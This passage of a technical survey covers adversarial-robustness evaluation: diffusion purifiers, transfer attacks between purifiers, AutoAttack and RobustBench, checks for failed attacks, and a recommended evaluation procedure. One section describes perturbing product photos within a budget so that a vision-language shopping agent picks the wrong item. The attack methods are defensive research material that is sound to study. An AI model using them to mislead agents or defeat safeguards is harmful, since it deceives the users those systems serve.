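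If an attack has changed a color value from 120 to 128, the network should output −8 for that value at every point along the line from 128 back to 120. To purify an image, the system takes ten steps and adds a tenth of the network's output at each step. It adds no noise, so the result is deterministic and fine detail survives.

Collaert and colleagues trained one version on PGD examples, another on CW examples, and a third only to turn noise into images. The third version purifies much as DiffPure does, with fresh noise at each step. The table gives average accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The first four attacks are gray-box and use all 10,000 test images. BPDA and DiffHammer attack through the purifier, with three runs on 512 images.

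| Purifier | No attack | PGD | CW | Square | APGD, ℓ2 | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.00 | 92.23 | 91.45 | 64.96 | 16.40 | 13.34 | 1.17 |
| FlowPure, trained on CW | 95.96 | 87.33 | 94.36 | 67.74 | 51.84 | 23.43 | 1.11 |
| FlowPure, trained on noise | 89.60 | 88.81 | 89.44 | 88.48 | 89.07 | 73.95 | 43.12 |
| DiffPure | 89.99 | 89.10 | 89.82 | 88.90 | 89.25 | 71.74 | 40.64 |

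Each specialized version beats DiffPure by several points against the attack it trained on, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The version trained on PGD also does well against CW, but that test is easy because the CW attack ran with κ = 0, so its examples barely cross the decision boundary. Both versions fall more than 20 points behind DiffPure against Square, which makes patterns unlike those of PGD or CW. The version trained on PGD loses almost all its accuracy under an ℓ2 budget.

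All of those tests used attackers who didn't know about the purifier. When the attacker computes gradients through it, the two specialized versions' accuracy falls to about 1%. They are easier to attack because they are deterministic, and they change images so little that many adversarial perturbations can survive purification. The noise-based version keeps 43.12% accuracy, 2.5 points more than DiffPure, but that difference is about the size of the sampling error.

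Collaert and colleagues acknowledge that no purifier they tested offers meaningful protection against an attacker with full gradients. They argue that most real attackers know the classifier, which is often an open model, but not the purifier, and that researchers should study that case more. The specialized version is a good choice for an operator who accepts this assumption and expects PGD, but not if the attacker switches to Square, which requires no knowledge of the purifier.

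### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to others

The case for gray-box testing rests on the assumption that an attacker who doesn't know the purifier will ignore purification. In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested an attacker who guesses that some purifier is present and prepares the attack using a different one.

The attacker has the defended system's ResNet-50 classifier and puts a simple diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps in front of it. The attacker runs PGD through both for 40 steps with a budget of 4/255, averaging over five draws at each step, then submits the image to systems with eight other purifiers, without any queries or adjustments. The table gives the percentage of 500 ImageNet-type images that each system misclassified. The first column of figures shows errors that the purifier causes by itself.

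| Purifier in the attacked system | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the attacker's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
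| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

Under the plain attack, DiffPure, ContrastDiff and Divide-and-Conquer make barely more errors than on clean images. The prepared attack fools every system on more than half of the images, with an average success rate of 79.5% across the eight purifiers. The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier. SSNI, which sets the noise level separately for each image, makes the fewest errors without an attack but is one of the worst under the prepared attack.

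The attack's success depends heavily on which purifier the attacker uses to prepare it. When the team used a mean filter instead, the attack fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of the images. Perturbations that survive a strong purifier usually survive a weak one, but the reverse is rarely true. The paper supports this explanation with maps of the parts of an image that still affect each purifier's output. The maps overlapped for every pair of purifiers, and stronger purifiers left smaller areas for an attacker to use.

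The specialized attacks transferred to DiffPure less well than PGD with EOT. Attacks prepared on the same three-step purifier fooled DiffPure on 47.2% of images for DiffHammer, 60.0% for DiffAttack and 63.6% for PGD with EOT. DiffHammer targets the random draws on which one particular purifier is weak, and those may be of little use against another.

These results show that keeping the choice of purifier secret gives much less protection than a gray-box score suggests. They also cast doubt on defenses that switch between purifiers at random. However, the attacker had the exact classifier, which was held fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier. The results therefore don't show how well such images would work against a system whose classifier and purifier are both unknown.

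### Purifying the images that AI agents see

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues tested purifiers in front of an AI agent that shops on web pages using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Each page shows five products, and the agent must pick the one it was asked for. The attacker can alter the photo of one wrong product, within a perturbation budget of 64/255, to try to make the agent choose it. That budget is eight times the usual one on CIFAR-10, so the results aren't comparable with those above.

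The first attacker knows the agent's model but nothing about the defense. The second computes the attack through the defense on the page itself, using BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers. The table gives the percentage of pages on which the agent still chose correctly, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Defense | Pages | Attacker unaware of the defense | Adaptive attacker |
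|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3 (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 60 | 39.6 (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1 (5.0 to 20.0) |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0 (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8 (38.3 to 63.3) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 60 | 87.5 (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5 (45.0 to 70.0) |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 60 | 89.2 (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8 (70.8 to 90.0) |
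| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 (25.0 to 65.0) | 30.0 (10.0 to 50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 (10.0 to 45.0) | 10.0 (0.0 to 25.0) |

JPEG and added noise lost most of their accuracy under the adaptive attack, and their accuracy intervals before and after it don't overlap. With only 60 pages, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. For SSNI and DiffCAP, with 20 pages each, the intervals are too wide to estimate well how much the adaptive attack affected accuracy.

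The purifier with one fixed noise level and both versions of Divide-and-Conquer did much better than JPEG and noise under both attacks, but their adaptive scores are probably too high. The adaptive attack ran for 60 iterations with two random draws each. When Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 iterations and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points (2.5 to 30.0) for the purifier with one fixed noise level and by 2.5 points (0 to 7.5) for four-step Divide-and-Conquer.

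An attacker can prepare for compression in general without knowing the defense. In a second task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker had a budget of 8/255. JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy on 126 images when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. Adding an attack prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered this to 57.1%, a drop of 9.8 points (5.0 to 15.1). JPEG had seemed robust partly because the attacker had prepared for the wrong settings.

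The agent test also revealed a drawback of purification that is easy to miss on small benchmark images. Diffusion purifiers usually resize an image to 256 × 256 pixels first. On photographs with text, resizing and purifying with Divide-and-Conquer lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points without any attack. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution, with a vote over 20 purified copies, lowered it by 4.0 points.

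Adapting the noise level to each image, as SSNI does, brought no benefit here. SSNI's estimate of how much noise an image needs hardly changed when an attacker added a smooth, large-scale pattern to a photo. In the gray-box test on web-shop pages, a fixed noise level with the same effect on clean accuracy was 18.3 points more robust than SSNI (8.3 to 30.0). Apparently, the estimate worked for the fine-grained perturbations its designers had in mind but failed on smooth patterns, which they hadn't considered.

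### Claims that stronger attacks have yet to test

Some recent purifiers have high reported scores under more careful tests than DiffPure's original one. PurSAMERE, by Hoang and colleagues, keeps 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in one setting, even against an attacker who knows the random seeds. But Hoang and colleagues computed the attack with identity BPDA. DiffPure kept 81.45% under identity BPDA and only 46.84% under a better gradient, so the important test for PurSAMERE is an attack that uses the exact gradient through its purification, with checkpointing if memory runs short. No one has tried this attack. With the seeds known, it would not need to average over draws and should take far less compute than the attacks on DiffPure.

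*TARO*, also from 2026, tests its diffusion purifier with the same 50 steps and 15 draws that Hill and colleagues used in 2020. Their purifier kept 54.90% accuracy under BPDA and EOT. When *MEFA* computed exact gradients through a purifier of the same type, that purifier kept 6.08%, although the two models may differ in other ways. The corresponding test for *TARO* is 200 or more steps of PGD with exact gradients and at least 20 draws, followed by DiffHammer with repeated submissions. Until someone runs that test, *TARO*'s score should be compared with DiffPure's 2022 score rather than its later ones.

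Adaptive attacks easily defeat JPEG compression. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues also broke learned compressors whose output looks blurred or artificial, but compressors that produce realistic images resisted their attacks much better. These compressors discard fine detail and generate plausible new detail during decompression, much as a diffusion purifier does. This may replace the attacker's pattern with a harmless one.

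Räber and colleagues tried seriously to break these systems, which most designers of purifiers have not done. But among diffusion purifiers, they broke only the weaker nine-step one described in the section on BPDA. No one has tried attacking the longer purifiers with checkpointed gradients averaged over many draws. An attacker could also use the method of the July 2026 study, preparing the images on the broken nine-step purifier and then submitting them to the realistic compressors.

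## Combining attacks into one evaluation and checking that they worked

DiffPure kept 81% accuracy under one attack and 46% under another at the same budget. An evaluation therefore needs several attacks, a rule for combining their results, and a way to tell whether each attack worked.

### Scoring input by input

Suppose an evaluator runs PGD, Square and DeCoWA on ten images with the same budget. The system classifies all ten correctly without an attack. A cross means that the attack made the system misclassify the image.

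| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | × | × | × | | | | | | | | 70% |
| Square | | | × | × | | | | | | | 80% |
| DeCoWA | | | | | × | | | | | | 90% |
| Any of the three | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |

The mean of the three scores is 80%. But half of the images have a known adversarial example within the budget, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. This figure is the worst-case robust accuracy:

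(1/n) Σₓ minₐ s(a, x),

where s(a, x) is 1 if the system correctly classifies attack a's version of image x, and 0 otherwise. The minimum comes before the average, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Reversing the order gives the lowest single score, 70%, which is also too high.

Like the average in ImageNet-UA, the 80% applies to an attacker who picks an attack at random. An attacker with a copy of the system can try all three on each image and submit one that works. Some attackers can't check their results in advance and will do worse, but the adversarial examples still exist, so 50% is the right bound for a claim about every change within ε.

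The separate scores aren't enough to calculate worst-case accuracy. If accuracy is 70% under PGD and 80% and 90% under two other attacks, worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from 40%, if the attacks break different images, to 70%, if PGD breaks every image that the others break. The evaluator therefore has to save the result of each attack on each image. Images that the system gets wrong without an attack also count as errors.

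The defense in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) shows how much this can matter. It runs an adversarially trained network twice, first to predict a label and then with only the neurons most important for that label. Kulkarni and Weng combined nine attacks, computing six of them on the network without the defense. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

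| System | AutoAttack | Worst case over nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| With the defense, no noise | 59.00 | 56.12 |
| With the defense, noise added in the first run | 60.26 | 57.46 |

Under AutoAttack, the version without noise seems to gain almost 3 points, but this gain disappears in the worst case. An image that fools the plain network makes the first guess wrong, and the second run then keeps the neurons for the wrong label. Adding noise makes the first guess harder to corrupt, and that version keeps a gain of 1.3 points.

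### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack does worst-case scoring automatically. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein fixed the settings:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations from one start.
2. APGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations toward each of nine wrong classes.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for 100 iterations toward each of nine classes.
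4. Square, with one run of 5,000 queries.

The attacks have different weaknesses. Very large logits can stall the first attack but not the second, and Square needs no gradient. Nine target classes cover every incorrect class on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a designer can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. For 13 models, it was more than 10 points lower. Even so, they present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack.

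*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and budgets: ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also lists that lower figure as the best known robust accuracy.

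*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four main tracks in July 2026. The largest track, CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, had 98 models. The newest was from 2024, so defenses published since then are missing. These 98 models average 87.5% clean accuracy, about 7.6 percentage points less than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 that also used 300 million synthetic training images. It has 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues. Bunzel instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. MeanSparse suppresses small variations inside an already trained network, and its accuracy fell to 73.10% when evaluators attacked it using APGD with BPDA.

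The same thing happened to other additions to trained networks. The table compares four entries with the networks they were built on, using the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. "Stable neural ODE" adds a block meant to reduce the effect of perturbations. Figures are percentages.

| Addition and dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Original network, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
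| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |

All four additions appear to improve on the original network under AutoAttack, but score below it when tested with another attack. For the neural ODE, transferring images made by running APGD on the original network was enough to show this. Two of the final differences are under 1 point, so those additions may have no effect.

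### Why a fixed package doesn't replace an adaptive attack

RobustBench accepts only defenses that AutoAttack can test reasonably well. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, randomized classifiers, and classifiers that run an optimization for each input. These three groups correspond roughly to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients in the section on BPDA and EOT.

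Most purifiers in the previous section fall into at least one of these groups. AutoAttack will still run on many of them, but nobody has shown that the robust accuracy it measures is reliable for such defenses.

Test-time defenses, which adjust the input or the network during classification, have done poorly in tests designed for them. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that none of the defenses they studied was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed model. Some weakened and slowed the network they were meant to protect. Kulkarni and Weng later tested three such defenses on three networks. Worst-case accuracy changed by between −0.40 and +0.50 points, even though one of the defenses takes 46 times as much computation as the network alone.

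AutoAttack can also mislead an evaluator who uses its images in a transfer test. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. If the evaluator passes those images to a second system, it classifies most of them correctly because they are clean. Kulkarni and Weng avoided this by also running versions of APGD that return the image with the highest loss, which may be close enough to the boundary to fool the defended system.

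Readers also can't tell from the name "AutoAttack" which part of the system the evaluator attacked. For example, *DRIFT* reports 74.30% for its random defense on an ImageNet network at 4/255, but this is a gray-box score because AutoAttack was run on the classifier alone. Designers can tune their defenses against AutoAttack because it is public, which is one reason Croce and colleagues ask for outside adaptive evaluations.

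### Five signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator distrust a gradient attack.

With sensible settings, an iterative attack such as PGD should find at least as many errors as the single-step attack FGSM, because it can take the same step and then continue. If it finds fewer, the search is probably stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at neighboring points but the model still predicts the correct label.

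A black-box attack beats a white-box one. As with Square and transfer attacks earlier, this means that the gradients misled the white-box attack.

If an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success, the attack is failing. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat gray. A deterministic classifier then gives every image the same label, which is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at this budget is missing adversarial examples that are easy to construct by hand.

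If random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, this suggests the gradient attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 for each image. Random points usually hit an adversarial example only if such examples make up a noticeable part of the permitted set. If one point in 100,000 fools the classifier, 100,000 random tries have a 63% chance of finding one. A gradient attack uses much more information, so it should do better.

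Every image permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, and it normally falls steeply. If a larger budget doesn't increase an attack's success, the attack isn't using the extra budget. Sometimes this is because its steps are too few or too small to reach the edge of the larger budget.

These checks can miss a weak attack. Against Lee and Kim's purifier, identity BPDA was slightly stronger than Square, as a white-box attack should be. But both attacks were weak, and comparing them with each other couldn't show that.

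### Automatic checks during the attack

Pintor and colleagues turned common failures into six measurements that a program can make while an attack runs.

| What the program checks | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or its computation fails | A component has no usable derivative | BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Random or jagged loss | Average over draws or nearby points |
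| The search passed through an adversarial example but returned another image | Faulty attack code | Return the best image found |
| The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten iterations | The attack stopped too early | More iterations or larger steps |
| The image fools the model used for the attack but not the real system | The attack ignores part of the defense | Attack the full defense |
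| The attack fails even without a budget | The search is stuck in a bad region | Change the loss |

The first two checks need only a few images, and Pintor and colleagues run them before the full attack. They run the unlimited-budget check last, if the attack still fails and the other checks have found nothing.

Pintor and colleagues found faulty PGD code in four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. It returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier, so an evaluator could record a successful attack as a failure. As with the five signs, a clean result rules out only known problems.

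### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

The checks so far look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack more directly, by giving it a network that certainly has adversarial examples. For a classifier with an ordinary final layer, the test works as follows:

1. Keep every layer except the last.
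2. Take a test image and make many random variants of it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer that labels the original and the inner variants 0 and the variants at the limit 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the attack under test on this two-class network, starting from the original image.
5. Repeat for the other test images and record how often the attack finds an image labeled 1.

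Every variant at the limit is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should succeed almost every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing success rate at 0.95. Most of the network's layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hinders the attack on the real defense should usually hinder it in this test too.

The test also needs a baseline, because the planted examples might be so common that any search would find them. If the attack uses 50 steps, the evaluator also tries about 50 random points. A score of 0.97 is strong evidence that the attack works if random points succeed on 5% of images, but weak evidence if they succeed on 90%. The evaluator can make the test harder by training the new layer on more inner variants or by moving the layer's decision boundary closer to the variants at the limit. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version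 and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack fails the test if random points then do nearly as well.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, all of which lost much of their accuracy to better attacks. Eleven of the evaluations failed. One defense, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15% and had not yet been broken. The attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04 on the test, so it missed the planted example 96% of the time. The evaluation code had left some layers in training mode, so the network changed during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and reduced the real defense's accuracy to at most 1%.

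A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are images that the detector accepts, but an attack that ignores the detector might still pass because the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector rejects, and the attack must find those. The original attack on one detector scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that also matched the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

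Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was sound but had been set to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected images the network had already misclassified. The planted task can't expose this error because its two-class network always classifies the starting image correctly. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

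If an evaluation fails the test, its results are unreliable, but the defense may still be robust. Passing doesn't prove that the evaluation is strong enough, since real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones. Defenses with unusual final layers need their own version of the test. Random purifiers do too, because a planted example may get a different label the next time the purifier runs.

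As similar but simpler tests, Carlini and colleagues recommend running the attack on a similar model without the defense, and running any new attack on defenses that others have already broken.

### Random defenses and repeated submissions

A randomized defense can classify the same image correctly on one submission and incorrectly on the next. Suppose two systems both have 50% accuracy under attack. The first always gets the same half of the images right, while the second has an independent 50% chance of being right each time any image is submitted. If the attacker can submit each image ten times and needs only one error, the first system's accuracy stays at 50%, while the second's falls to about 0.1%.

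An evaluation should report the average accuracy over fresh draws of the defense's randomness, and the share of images classified correctly every time over a stated number of submissions. When DiffPure was attacked with DiffHammer, the second figure was less than half the first. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker can resubmit an image. Measuring both without an attack shows how many errors the randomness causes by itself.

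Worst-case scoring can make a random defense look weaker than it is. If the defense errs on 5% of submissions even without an attack, and an evaluator runs nine useless attacks with one draw each, about 37% of the images will fail at least once. Accuracy would then appear to fall from 95% to about 63%. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of draws to choose the strongest attack for each image, then measure the result with new draws.

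### How many images are enough

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain score if the sample of images is small. For accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±1 point for 10,000 images, ±3 for 1,000 and ±10 for 100. The RobustBench software guide by Croce and colleagues includes a quick run on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 correctly before the attacks. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of those and APGD with DLR broke one more, leaving 52% accuracy. The full AutoAttack on the whole test set leaves the same network with 59.53%. The quick run gave a lower figure even though it used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, because the interval for 50 images is ±14 points.

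The formula fails at the extremes. If none of 100 images survive, it gives 0% ± 0, although the true survival rate could be as high as about 3%. Submitting each image 50 times measures the defense's randomness better, but it doesn't help much because the sample still has only 100 images.

Testing two defenses on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 images survive only with defense A and 20 survive only with defense B. A leads by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.5. If the evaluator had used a separate sample of 1,000 images for each defense and both scored about 50%, the interval would be about ±4.4, and a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

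None of these intervals covers the possibility that the attack was weak.

### What each attack contributes

| Attack | Access needed | Weakness it can expose | Common cause of false reassurance | Settings to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and APGD | Weights and usable gradients | Errors anywhere within the budget | Stuck search, vanishing gradients, too few steps | Norm, ε, loss, steps, step size, restarts |
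| CW | Weights and usable gradients | A decision boundary close to the image | κ = 0 against a preprocessor | κ, steps, search rounds, distance limit |
| Square | Scores for chosen images | Masked gradients | Low query limit, noisy or altered scores | ε, query limit, logits or probabilities |
| MCG | A surrogate, plus scores if a query attack follows | Weaknesses shared with the surrogate | Unsuitable surrogate, weak follow-up attack | Mode, surrogate, training data, follow-up, ε, query limit |
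| DeCoWA | A surrogate | Weaknesses shared across architectures | Surrogate too unlike the target | Surrogate weights, ε, success on the undefended target |
| BPDA | The full defense | Non-differentiable parts that only hide gradients | A stand-in that responds differently from the real part | Stand-in, parts replaced, steps |
| EOT | The full defense and its distribution | Randomness that only hides gradients | Too few draws | Draws per step, quantity averaged |
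| AutoAttack | Weights and usable gradients | Mistakes in the designer's own attack settings | Use on random defenses or on the classifier alone | Version, ε, part of the system attacked |
| Adaptive attack | The full defense | Flaws specific to this defense | An attack copied from an older defense, a loss that doesn't measure success | Code, time spent, failed attempts |

### An order of work

1. Write down the claim before testing: the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows and how often the attacker may submit an image. Choose the test images now, at least 1,000 if computation allows.
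2. Divide the attacks into a development group and a reserve. The reserve should contain attacks that work differently from those in the development group. A designer who develops with APGD and EOT could reserve Square, DeCoWA and CW with a large κ. Reserving a second version of PGD would add little.
3. Check the development attacks. Run them on the network without the defense, with an unlimited budget and on a planted weakness. Increase the steps and draws until accuracy stops falling.
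4. Build and tune the defense using only the development attacks and a separate set of images.
5. Freeze everything: code, weights, noise levels and detection thresholds.
6. Run all the attacks on the test images, including the reserve, and save the result for each image. Look for the five warning signs. If an attack is faulty, repair the attack and leave the defense alone.
7. If the designer changes the defense after seeing these results, return to step 4. The reserve attacks now belong to the development group, and the next version needs a new reserve.
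8. Finish with an adaptive attack on the frozen system, preferably by someone who didn't design it. An AI agent can make a first attempt. As Tramèr and colleagues advise, keep the attack simple at first. Test the adaptive attack on a planted weakness too, then add its results to the record for each image. Report the worst-case accuracy with its interval, next to the clean accuracy and the scores of the same network without the defense.
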